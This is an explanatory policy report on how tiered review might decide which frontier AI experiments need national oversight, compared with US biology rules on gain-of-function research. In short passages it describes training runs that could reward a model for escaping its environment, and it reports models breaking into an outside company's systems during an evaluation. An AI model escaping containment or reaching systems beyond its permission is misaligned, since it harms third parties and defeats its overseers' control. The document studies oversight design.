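# Tiered review of risky AI experiments: listed categories or risk criteria?

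## What is tiered review, and which AI experiments would it cover?

Tiered review is a way of overseeing risky research that assigns each experiment to a level before it starts. Each level has its own reviewer and conditions. Most work goes ahead freely or after a quick check by the organisation that runs it. A small share goes to a second reviewer, usually a government body or a government-appointed panel. Biologists have worked under such systems for about fifty years, and some legislators and campaign groups now want comparable controls on AI.

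The experiments involve frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An experiment here is planned work on such a model, whether a training run, a round of fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), a test, or an automated process in which AI systems carry out research themselves. People who favour tiered review disagree about how to decide which experiments need national review. Some want a list of experiment types, while others want someone to judge how much harm each experiment could do.

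### How a case moves through review

Suppose a team at an AI company wants to train a model to find security holes in software. The team first describes which model it will start from, what data it will use, which computers the model can reach during training, what results it expects, and how it would stop the run. Someone, often the lead researcher, then compares that description with the trigger, the condition that moves an experiment into a higher tier. The researcher may also have to sign an attestation, a statement that the experiment does or does not meet the trigger. This early step matters because an experiment that the researcher wrongly clears may never reach a reviewer.

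A case that meets the trigger goes to institutional review by the organisation's own committee or officer. The reviewer can clear the experiment, ask for changes (such as cutting the network connection or using a weaker model), or refer it to a government or government-appointed reviewer. This referral is called national escalation. The national reviewer may have the power to stop the experiment, or it may only advise the organisation, which then makes the final decision.

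China has the closest working example. Ten government agencies issued rules on AI ethics review in spring 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives an unofficial English translation. A project's leader applies to their organisation's ethics committee with a research plan, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. The translation lists "approval after modification" as one possible decision, but the Chinese text reprinted by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, has "re-review after modification", so the committee reviews the revised plan again.

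A provincial or central department then convenes a group of experts to review projects on a government list. The experts check whether the committee's opinion was compliant and reasonable, and report within another 30 days. The committee makes the final decision "based on" their conclusions, but the wording doesn't specify how free it is to depart from them.

### Experiments and releases

Reviewers can test a finished model before it is released, or made available to users, but when they review an experiment they often have only a plan.

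The US government's interventions in 2026 have mostly concerned releases. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the federal government access to models before public release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models as a limited preview at the government's request, and that the administration cleared a broad launch in July. A review at this stage comes after the model has been built, which is too late if the dangerous part of the work was training or testing it.

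The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a collection of safety practices for developers, warned that merely developing a high-risk system can lead to harm if the system leaks, if someone steals it, or if it causes damage while the company uses it internally.

Training runs are one kind of experiment that tiered review would cover. In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, a model acts, receives a score, and changes so that it scores higher. Some of those actions can involve real software on real servers. If a flaw in the barrier around the training environment lets the model reach the internet, and doing so raises its score, training can reinforce that behaviour. Training can also produce abilities that nobody planned. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues that developers need to monitor capabilities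 throughout a run, since even good forecasts based on computing power and data will sometimes be wrong.

Testing an AI model can itself be risky. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as attack a computer network. To find the limit of what the model can do, testers may switch off the filters and refusals that would protect the public after release. Safety then depends mainly on how well the test environment contains the model.

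Theft is different because stopping the experiment does not help. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever copies the file can run the model without the developer's consent. The UK government noted that a thief might steal the model before the developer has added important safeguards. Belfield also raises the risks of sabotage and espionage, and observes that the highest of the five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, would require AI companies to work quite differently, with more vetting of staff and tighter access to hardware.

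An AI system can also act on computers that belong to other people. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, OpenAI models, some of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in the summer of 2026.

Tiered review is hard to apply to models used only inside a company. A company can use an unreleased model for months to write code and run tests for the next model. A rule about releases would not cover this, and nobody may have planned a single "experiment" for a committee to review. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is sceptical of new AI rules in general. He nevertheless finds it more practical, at least in principle, to make developers evaluate internal models before using them to build successors than to ban self-improving AI outright, though he still asks who would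 set the criteria. A tiered system would need rules for when this kind of use counts as an experiment and when a change in it requires a fresh review.

### Lists and risk criteria

An enumerated category is a type of experiment named on a list, and any experiment that matches the description triggers review. A risk criterion triggers review based on a judgement of likely harm, whatever the type of experiment.

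Suppose a town bans forty named chemicals to keep poisons out of its workshops. An inspector can check a label against the list in a minute, and workshop owners know in advance what is banned. But a chemist who invents an equally deadly compound breaks no rule until the town adds it to the list. The ban also covers a teacher who keeps a sealed gram of a listed chemical, even if nobody is in danger.

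The town could instead ban anything likely to poison people. That rule would cover the new compound and probably exempt the teacher. But the inspector would have to consider dose, storage and who might be exposed, and two competent inspectors could disagree. The workshop owner may honestly believe that their stock is safe.

A reviewer applying a list only needs to know what the experiment is, while one applying a risk criterion has to estimate how likely the experiment is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. A simple criterion multiplies probability by severity and compares the result with a threshold. An experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage then has an expected harm of $1 million, and so does an experiment with a 1 in 10 chance of causing $10 million of damage. A government that mainly fears catastrophes might want only the first to go to national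 review, so it would need a criterion that gives severity extra weight.

A threshold of computing power works more like a list entry than the measure of risk it resembles. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone with the records can check whether a model exceeds the threshold without judging what the model is for or what it might do.

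Many systems use a hybrid rule, which combines a list with a risk criterion. Such a rule might send an experiment to higher-level review only if it is on the list and a reviewer thinks serious harm is plausible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how US biology policy now combines a ban on federal funding for defined dangerous research with risk-based oversight of other life-science work.

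China's AI rules use different triggers at different steps. A project enters institutional review if it may pose ethical risks to things like human dignity, public order or health, which is a risk criterion. It goes on to the experts if it appears on a list with three entries:

- human–machine systems with a significant impact on behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
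- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve safety or health risks.

Applying the list still takes some judgement, because it uses words like "significant" and "highly". None of the entries mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or the automation of AI research, so a project of that sort would go to the experts only if it also fit one of the three descriptions.

### Who applies the trigger

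Who should review an experiment is a separate choice from what triggers the review. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes requiring a licence for training runs that use more than 10^25 operations, with a licensing body as the reviewer. The system would be much weaker if a company committee did the reviewing at the same threshold.

A draft bill from the AI company Anthropic has a very different trigger and different reviewers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, so the rule combines risk criteria with listed categories.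 Private evaluators, whom the developer may pay, would look for such risks and report them to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

Other legislators would put more of this power in one office. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a bill that would in effect require developers to get credentials from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before they work on "advanced" AI. The head of the department would also define "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology changes.

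People arguing about lists and judgement can easily confuse the choice of what triggers a review with the choice of who applies that trigger. Someone who distrusts risk criteria may mostly distrust company staff applying them to their own projects. An outside reviewer would partly address that worry without changing the trigger.

### Why AI experiments are hard to sort

A committee that reviews a biology experiment can start by asking which organism is involved, but for AI experiments there is no equally easy first question. Two teams might use the same chips, the same starting model and nearly the same training code, but one rewards its model for finding and repairing software flaws, while the other rewards its model for finding and exploiting them. Much of the work is identical, and the first team's model may also be good at the second team's task.

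Lorica finds the same problem in proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. He asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, and whether the answer changes if the agent also runs the experiments and picks the best results. A category broad enough to include all the hazardous cases would also cover a lot of routine programming, but a narrow one would let developers continue much the same work under another description.

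Risk criteria avoid this problem, but they depend on forecasts, and the results of AI experiments are hard to forecast. Belfield suggests that developers could share the planned computing power, the length of the run, a description of the data and the capabilities they expect. These details should be consistent with one another, and if they aren't, a government has grounds to ask more questions. Biological sequence data in the training set would be a reason to look harder at biological risks. Even with this information, reviewers may not foresee every result.

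In a 2023 document, the UK government called for thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. It also conceded that the science of evaluation was too young to detect all the identified risks reliably. As one remedy, it suggested setting thresholds deliberately low, so that precautions start before a model reaches the point of real danger. In a tiered system, low thresholds would send more harmless experiments to national review.

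### The position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, we had found no rule that requires a developer to get national approval for an individual frontier AI experiment before starting it. China comes closest, but most applicants there go to provincial authorities for expert review, and the organisation's own committee (or a review centre it hires) makes the final decision. The scheme is also very new. The industry ministry began a pilot in selected provincial-level regions in May, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

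In the United States, Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Six large technology companies have also signed an accord with the White House. Their next deadline is 31 December, by which each is to have formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

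## How did biology use lists to decide which experiments need national review?

American biologists have worked under two sets of lists. The older set dates from 1976 and is meant to prevent accidents with genetically engineered organisms. The government wrote the newer set after the anthrax attacks of 2001 to identify legitimate research that someone could use to cause harm. The same experiment can be classified differently under the two sets.

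### The NIH Guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, published its guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1976. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of genetic material, often from different species, and in the 1970s nobody knew how dangerous the resulting organisms might be. Wolinetz (2024), a former head of NIH's science policy office, told a Senate committee in *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* that researchers were under heavy pressure to accept oversight or see the techniques prohibited. This qualifies the common account of the guidelines as a case of scientists regulating themselves.

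NIH isn't a regulatory agency, so it enforces the guidelines through its grants. An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA work must follow the guidelines in all such work it conducts or sponsors, whoever funds it. If the institution breaks the guidelines, NIH can suspend its funding or require prior NIH approval for any or all of its recombinant DNA projects.

Each institution runs its own biosafety committee. The current text, from April 2024, sorts experiments into six classes:

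| Class | What falls into it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe a drug resistance that it isn't known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control | NIH's director and the committee approve before the start |
| III-B | Making DNA that carries genes for extremely potent toxins; experiments equivalent to one already approved under III-A | NIH's science policy office and the committee approve before the start |
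| III-C | Putting engineered genetic material into human research participants | The committee approves before the start, along with any other regulator whose approval the study needs |
| III-D | Most engineering of disease-causing microbes, many animal experiments, cultures of more than 10 litres | The committee approves before the start |
| III-E | Experiments that fit none of the other classes | The researcher notifies the committee on starting, and the committee reviews the work afterwards |
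| III-F | Exempt work, such as an exact copy of a natural sequence from a single source | Nobody, under these guidelines |

The toxin entry comes close to a pure list. It uses a limit of 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight for the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals in a test, so two committees with the same toxicity data should reach the same answer. For a 70-kilogram animal, the limit is 7 micrograms, roughly a tenth of the weight of a grain of table salt. Botulinum and tetanus toxins have LD50s well below that.

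The drug-resistance entry is a hybrid rule, because it applies only if someone judges that the new resistance could weaken control of a disease in people, animals or crops. A committee that is unsure can ask NIH to decide, and it can also consult NIH about an experiment outside the category that still raises public health concerns. When NIH reviews a case, it publishes the proposal for at least 15 days of public comment and sets the containment conditions itself. Later cases can be quicker, because the director doesn't have to review a new experiment if NIH's science policy office finds it equivalent to one the director has approved.

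Universities summarize these rules for their researchers, and some of the detail gets lost. Middle Tennessee State University's summary (MTSU, 2026) omits the condition about disease control from the drug-resistance entry, which turns a hybrid rule back into a plain list entry. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists human gene transfer among the experiments that need NIH approval, although the current text requires only the local committee's approval. This may be left over from an older rule, under which a national advisory committee reviewed individual gene transfer studies. NIH ended that practice in 2019 on the grounds that clinical research already had robust oversight. Oregon also sensibly advises its researchers to register any experiment whose category they aren't sure of.

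Class III-E covers new kinds of experiments that nobody foresaw and that fit no other class. Researchers can begin this work on the day they file the paperwork, at the lowest level of containment. The guidelines acknowledge the risk in this, saying that they "will never be complete or final" because nobody can foresee every experiment. Wolinetz notes that NIH has amended them dozens of times.

The classes determine who reviews an experiment, but researchers and committees still use a lot of judgement to decide how to contain it. They start from four risk groups, which rank microbes by how seriously they harm healthy adults and whether treatments exist, and then consider what the experiment would do to the microbe. NIH calls this assessment "ultimately a subjective process", but a committee generally needs NIH's approval to use weaker containment than the guidelines specify.

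### The Fink Report's seven experiments

The NIH Guidelines deal with biosafety, which means protecting people from microbes. After 2001, officials worried more about biosecurity, which means keeping microbes and knowledge about them away from anyone who would use them to do harm. Wolinetz describes a fear that published papers could serve as blueprints, for instance by explaining how to make a mousepox virus more virulent.

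In 2004 a National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink Report. It proposed extra review for seven kinds of experiment, namely those that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
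- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which species a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- make a biological agent or toxin usable as a weapon.

According to *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), most of the categories in the July 2026 policy on high-risk research were already in the report. But these categories are harder to apply than NIH's toxin limit. A biologist can look up how poisonous a toxin is, but whether an experiment will make a virus spread more easily is often what the experiment is meant to test.

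The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2005 on the report's recommendation, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). The board spent years considering which research to cover. Wolinetz, who later helped to administer it, recalls that experts never settled on a workable definition. Every version either included too many low-risk studies or missed some that might be dangerous.

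### Fifteen agents and seven experiment types

The government called this problem dual-use research of concern (DURC). ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, from the preparedness office of the US health department, defines it as life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply, with broad consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

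That is a risk criterion, and officials didn't trust it to work alone. They applied it only to experiments that used one of 15 named agents and toxins and also fell into one of seven experiment types. The agents included the Ebola and smallpox viruses, highly pathogenic bird flu, and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. The experiment types largely followed the Fink Report, with changes such as a new entry for recreating an extinct agent from the list. A 2012 policy set out how federal agencies should oversee such work, and a 2014 policy gave duties to the institutions that received federal money.

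Suppose a university team with a federal grant wants to pass H5N1 bird flu from ferret to ferret until it spreads through the air. The researcher first checks the agent, and highly pathogenic bird flu is one of the 15. The researcher then checks the experiment type, and the whole aim is to make the virus spread more easily, so the project meets both parts of the test and goes to the institution's review body. (Most institutions gave this job to their existing biosafety committee.)

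The review body must then decide whether the project meets the DURC definition. If it does, the institution informs the federal funder and the two agree on a plan to reduce the risk, which might mean tighter containment or more care over what the team publishes. The work would normally go ahead, and Wolinetz stresses that the policy was not designed to stop experiments.

If the team does the same thing with the SARS coronavirus, the case ends at the first check because SARS isn't one of the 15 on the list. The researcher doesn't have to report anything to the review body, even though SARS already infects people and the experiment could make it spread more easily. Institutions could choose to review such work anyway, but ASPR notes that the federal government would not oversee it under these policies.

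### Bird flu and review before funding

The ferret case is close to what happened. NIH had funded teams at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and at Erasmus University in the Netherlands to study how bird flu might become transmissible between mammals. The NSABB saw their two papers before publication and, for the first time, recommended against publishing. It later reversed that recommendation. The viruses already existed when the board saw the papers, so it could only advise on who should learn how to make them.

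The NIH Guidelines would not have required national review of this work, and the current text still doesn't require it just because an engineered H5N1 virus spreads between mammals. Such a virus belongs to class III-D. It needs strict containment, but only the local committee has to approve the work. It moves up to class III-A if the researchers design it to resist antiviral drugs. The reason is partly historical, since the guidelines were about containing organisms safely, and a well-run laboratory can do that with a dangerous virus. Other federal rules also apply to H5N1, including the security rules for select agents, the government's term for especially dangerous microbes and toxins.

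After the dispute, the government narrowed the NSABB's job. According to the National Academies, under its April 2012 charter the board could no longer give guidance on specific experiments that were especially complex or of a new type. In 2013 the health department introduced its own review of funding proposals for research on transmissible H5N1. In 2014 a run of safety lapses in federal laboratories shifted the debate from publication to whether anyone should do this research at all. That October, NIH stopped funding "gain of function" experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses during a White House policy review, which took three years and produced an 1,100-page study of risks and benefits.

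The health department's 2017 framework, often called P3CO, replaced the pause. It covered research likely to create or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning a pathogen that someone had made more transmissible or virulent, and that was likely both to spread widely among people and to cause severe disease. The framework used this definition instead of a list of agents. The funding agency, usually NIH, picked out proposals that seemed to fit. A panel of government experts on infectious disease, security, public health and other subjects then reviewed each one before the agency decided whether to fund it.

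The timing gave the reviewers much more influence than the NSABB had over the bird flu papers. They could recommend against funding or write safety conditions into the grant. But grant applications are confidential, so outsiders could see little of how the panel reached its decisions. Scientists publicly criticised this in 2019.

### What the lists missed and what they caught needlessly

The clearest failure of the 15-agent list was that people could comply with it without thinking about risk, which Wolinetz calls "checkbox compliance." Anyone who worked with a different agent could ignore the policy, although almost any human pathogen might be dangerous in one of the seven experiment types. All 15 were also select agents, so the policy added scrutiny to microbes that the government already watched closely. At a 2017 workshop, however, NIH heard that some institutions were voluntarily reviewing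 agents outside the list.

Horsepox is the usual example of an experiment that the list missed. In 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta published their synthesis of the horsepox virus, which may no longer exist in nature, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. Horsepox itself is not a serious threat to people, but critics worried that much the same method might recreate smallpox, a related virus. Smallpox was on the 15-agent list but horsepox wasn't, and the entry for recreating extinct agents covered only agents on the list. The experiment would therefore not have met the first condition of the American test.

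I would not put all the blame on the list, though.

The laboratory was in Canada and a private company funded the work, so the US policies would not have applied even if horsepox had been on the list.

The 2017 framework used a definition instead of a list of agents, but it too drew complaints that it was narrow. When the NSABB reviewed both systems in 2023, it objected that the framework covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A virus that spread very easily but killed only a small share of those infected could fall outside the framework and still kill a great many people. The board also wanted the DURC policy to cover the seven experiment types in any pathogen, and it wanted to end blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance. The Institute for Progress supported the board's recommendations in *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use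 Research* (2023), but wanted to keep an exemption for work on countermeasures during a declared emergency.

By early 2023 the health department's panel, the top tier of review, had reviewed only three projects. Very little research may have been dangerous enough to need its review, or the definition and the funders' screening may have kept risky projects away from it. It is hard to tell which without knowing how many proposals the funders considered and decided not to refer.

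Lists can also cover too much. The 2014 funding pause named MERS, so it covered early attempts to develop animals for studying the disease. Researchers need such animals to test vaccines and drugs, and NIH had to grant exemptions so that some of this work could continue. Virologists also objected to the phrase "gain of function", which in their field describes a wide range of ordinary experiments, and the 2017 policy dropped it.

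### The two categories of 2024

In May 2024 the White House science office combined the DURC and P3CO systems into one policy. Category 1 replaced DURC and covered many more agents than the original 15. Category 2 replaced P3CO and covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

The researcher made the first assessment in both categories, and the institution's review body checked it. For Category 1, the institution then worked with the federal funder on a plan to reduce the risk. A Category 2 proposal also needed department-level review before it could be funded. Wolinetz found the steps fairly similar to the old ones, but saw more independence in the departmental review and more contact between researchers, institutions and funders.

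The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, the president ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The July 2026 policy has since replaced it, along with the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017, as Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research* explains.

### The case for lists

The best argument for the 15-agent list is that it ended a deadlock. Experts had argued for years about what counted as dangerous research, and meanwhile institutions had no federal rule to apply. With the list, a researcher who worked on an unlisted bacterium knew at once that the policy didn't apply, and one who worked on anthrax knew that it might. Committees could study a small number of projects closely and leave the rest of the university's biology alone.

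Despite her criticism, Wolinetz thinks the policy changed how people worked. Scientists who handled the listed agents were used to thinking about infections and stolen samples, and the policy made them also consider whether their results could be dangerous.

Lists are also easier to back with penalties. The select agent rules are the only regulations in the system Wolinetz describes. They name nearly 70 agents and toxins, and nobody may work with one unless the government has approved both the person and the laboratory. Violators face fines and criminal charges. It would be harder to prosecute someone for misjudging a risk. But these controls also deter useful research on listed microbes, and adding a new threat takes a formal regulatory process.

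Answers were less certain on the other side of the grid, where researchers had to say what they expected an experiment to do. The Institute for Progress complained that definitions differed between institutions and that lab groups often didn't follow the methods they had proposed for identifying risky work. It wanted numerical definitions where possible, and cited the select agent entry for Newcastle disease virus, which infects birds. One way for a strain to count as virulent is to score 0.7 or more on a standard test in day-old chicks. The test gives laboratories a clear answer about a strain they already have, but a committee reviewing a proposed experiment would still have to predict the score.

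NIH is rewriting its guidelines, but the current version remains in force, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. Most categories in the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) are still lists of agents and procedures, although NIH promises categories "based on risk". A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that a single committee member could approve some low-risk classes of work under the draft, whereas the current rules forbid approval by one member.

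The draft's biggest change concerns unfamiliar organisms. An experiment would need approval from NIH as well as the local committee if its agent is new, emerging or has come from animals, and the standard biosafety manual gives no risk group or minimum containment level for it. The draft's examples of work that needs NIH's approval don't include drug resistance or potent toxins. Comments closed on 19 October, and a timeline from NIH (2026) put the final policy in autumn 2026.

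## Why did US biology policy move from a list to risk criteria in 2026?

Under the old dual-use policy, researchers didn't have to consider misuse further if their microbe wasn't on a list of 15 agents. In 2023, the government's advisers asked it to stop limiting the policy to those agents, and in July 2026 the White House dropped the list. Federal oversight of dangerous biology now depends on what an experiment might produce and how much harm might follow.

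The policy barely explains the change, describing it in one sentence at the start of its definitions as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach." NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, explained it more fully in the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). He wrote that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for how they evaluate and report dangerous work. A short list of agents is poorly suited to a duty that applies to everyone, because it exempts most laboratories from assessing risks.

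### The executive order of 2025

In May 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and required agencies to replace the 2024 policy. Bhattacharya argued at the signing that such research doesn't protect anyone from pandemics and might cause one through a laboratory leak. He said the order would let the public refuse to take that risk.

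NIH acted within days. According to a University of Maine notice to researchers, NIH would end its support for dangerous gain-of-function work by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend its support for all other such work until a new policy was in force. NIH's notice defined this work as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more transmissible or better at causing disease. The definition named no agents, so a list already no longer determined which NIH-funded work was covered.

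Universities had spent months preparing for the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found that by 9 May only NIH had told its grantees how it would apply the order. Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines for the new restrictions had passed without a policy, and that NIH still seemed to be funding some risky virology. The replacement policy took more than 14 months.

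### Seven outcomes and a test of harm

The United States Government (2026) dated its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* 20 July and released it on 28 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, at home or abroad. To count as DGOF, an experiment with a biological agent must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

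- enhancing the agent's harmful consequences;
- disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
- making the agent resistant to preventive measures or treatments that are useful in medicine or farming, or helping it to evade detection;
- increasing the agent's stability, its transmissibility or the ability to disseminate it;
- altering its host range or tropism, meaning the species or tissues that it infects;
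- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

A footnote adds mirror organisms to the entry on harmful consequences. These organisms are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them.

The experiment must also be one that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security, the environment or another critical system. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. It sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. The harm may also come from an information hazard, meaning knowledge that someone could use to cause damage.

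The government removed the agents from the policy, but it still contains a list, most of which goes back to the Fink Report, so the policy remains a hybrid rule.

Almost any microbe can now meet the first part of the definition. A biological agent is any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage equipment or natural resources. Even bread mould qualifies, because it spoils food. Which experiments are covered therefore depends mostly on the test of societal consequences, which requires judgement, instead of on the list of 15.

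In *Potential Changes to Policies for Oversight DURC P3CO* (2023), MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, found that the old dual-use policy was easier to put into practice because it listed the agents and experiment types it covered. It also criticised the overlapping federal policies for using similar terms in different ways, which led researchers and committees to interpret them inconsistently. A single policy should help with the overlap.

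The new policy treats cases that were difficult under the old system differently. No federal agency may fund the ferret experiments with H5N1 bird flu, because they are meant to make the virus more transmissible, and it might then cause a pandemic. The old dual-use policy would normally have allowed them. The SARS coronavirus, which wasn't on the list of 15, now gets the same treatment as bird flu. Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy, also considers the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus banned.

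The horsepox experiment is a less certain case. If the virus is extinct in nature, making it from ordered DNA falls under the last of the seven outcomes. A reviewer who worried that someone could use the method to make smallpox could reasonably decide that the experiment meets the trigger, because the definition of societal consequences includes information hazards. Another reviewer might answer that the method added little to what virologists already knew.

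### Prohibited and potential research

The policy separates DGOF research, which the government won't fund, from "potential DGOF" research, which it may fund after national review. Potential DGOF research "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences for society. The two categories differ in what the researchers intend and how likely the outcome is.

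| Prospect of a listed outcome, where serious societal harm is possible | Status | Federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Technically possible, but experts think it highly unlikely | Neither category | Ordinary funding process |
| Experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood" | Potential DGOF | Only after the national review body makes a recommendation |
| The team seeks it, there is a substantial risk of it, or it has happened | DGOF | Prohibited |

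The phrase "non-trivial likelihood" comes from the policy's definition of "the potential" to produce an outcome. The definition refers to what people with relevant expertise would generally expect, and doesn't require them to have high confidence that the outcome will happen.

The policy attaches no percentages to "non-trivial" or "substantial". Suppose two reviewers agree that a virus has a 5% chance of becoming more transmissible during an experiment. One considers 5% a non-trivial likelihood and sends the project to national review. The other considers 5% a substantial risk for a possible pandemic virus and concludes that the government can't fund the project. More laboratory data wouldn't settle the disagreement, because they already agree on the probability.

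Research can qualify as DGOF because of what a team intends, even if the team will probably fail. For example, trying to make a pathogen resistant to a vaccine is DGOF research if success could have serious consequences. An experiment that looked safe when the agency funded it can also become DGOF because of its results.

The ban may also not be absolute. The policy's opening paragraph rules out some research "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the DGOF definition calls for weighing possible benefits to vaccines and drugs against possible harm to society. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* likewise describes the banned work as posing the highest risks "without commensurate benefits". It isn't clear whether a large enough benefit takes an experiment out of the prohibited category or only helps a borderline project get funded.

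### From attestation to national review

Suppose a university team wants to grow a bat virus in human airway cells to test a new drug. The virus might adapt to human cells, though the team doesn't want it to. The principal investigator, who leads the project, must decide before applying for federal money whether the work is DGOF or potential DGOF, and must attest to that conclusion in writing. In this case the right answer is probably "potential DGOF".

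The investigator then does an initial risk–benefit analysis with the university's institutional review entity. This committee has at least five members, who must know enough life science to judge such work and have no conflict of interest in the projects they review. The policy encourages universities to add people from the local community and from the existing biosafety committee. A designated official certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate.

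If the funding agency is considering the proposal, it checks the attestation and looks for risky work that the investigator and university missed. It then asks the investigator and the committee for a full risk–benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include changes to the experiment that prevent it from becoming DGOF. For example, the airway-cell team might use a weakened virus or limit how long the virus can grow. The plan can still include tighter containment and more careful publication, the usual measures under the old dual-use policy, but these are no longer enough on their own.

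The agency passes the assessment and plan to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole federal government. Its members are officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology to cybersecurity and law enforcement. The panel should make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the documents, "to the extent practicable". The funding agency makes the final decision, and the policy doesn't specify whether the agency can fund a project against the panel's advice.

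An agency head can ask for a faster review when the possible benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. The agency head must first consult the White House science office and the president's national security adviser. The panel then has 30 days.

Each year, the panel may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations, in which an investigator declares that a project doesn't meet the trigger. The policy sets no minimum. If an investigator wrongly clears three projects and the panel audits a random 25% of attestations, the chance that it picks at least one of the three is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, and the auditors would still have to notice the mistake. If the panel audits only 5%, the chance of picking one is about 14%.

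Even modest audits would fill a gap in the old system, in which outsiders couldn't tell why so few projects reached the health department's panel. Auditing a random sample of cleared projects would give some idea of how many risky ones are wrongly cleared. But the public might not see the result, since the panel only has to publish an annual report on its recommendations. GAO, Congress's audit office, had urged the health department in January 2026 to tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces such risks (*High Risk Research*, 2026).

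### Surprises and penalties

Oversight continues after the grant begins. The university's committee must check at least once a year that the team is following its plan, and the funding agency must approve any changes. If a project may have become DGOF, the investigator must stop at once and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. Work must also stop after a lesser change, such as an ordinary project turning out to be potential DGOF, while the university analyses the risk and informs the agency.

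EBRC (2025), an engineering biology consortium, had asked for a procedure of this kind. It wanted the policy to explain what a laboratory should do if its research came under the rules after experiments had started.

An investigator who fails to recognise and report unexpected DGOF research can lose existing federal grants and be ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. The government may treat one recipient's violation as a violation by the whole institution. A law-firm analysis, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), also warns of liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. The policy supports such cases by requiring grantees to confirm that compliance is material to the government's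 decision to pay them.

Under these rules, universities that receive federal life-science funding must check all their life-science research against the definitions, including privately funded work and work that nobody considers dangerous.

### Private money and computer models

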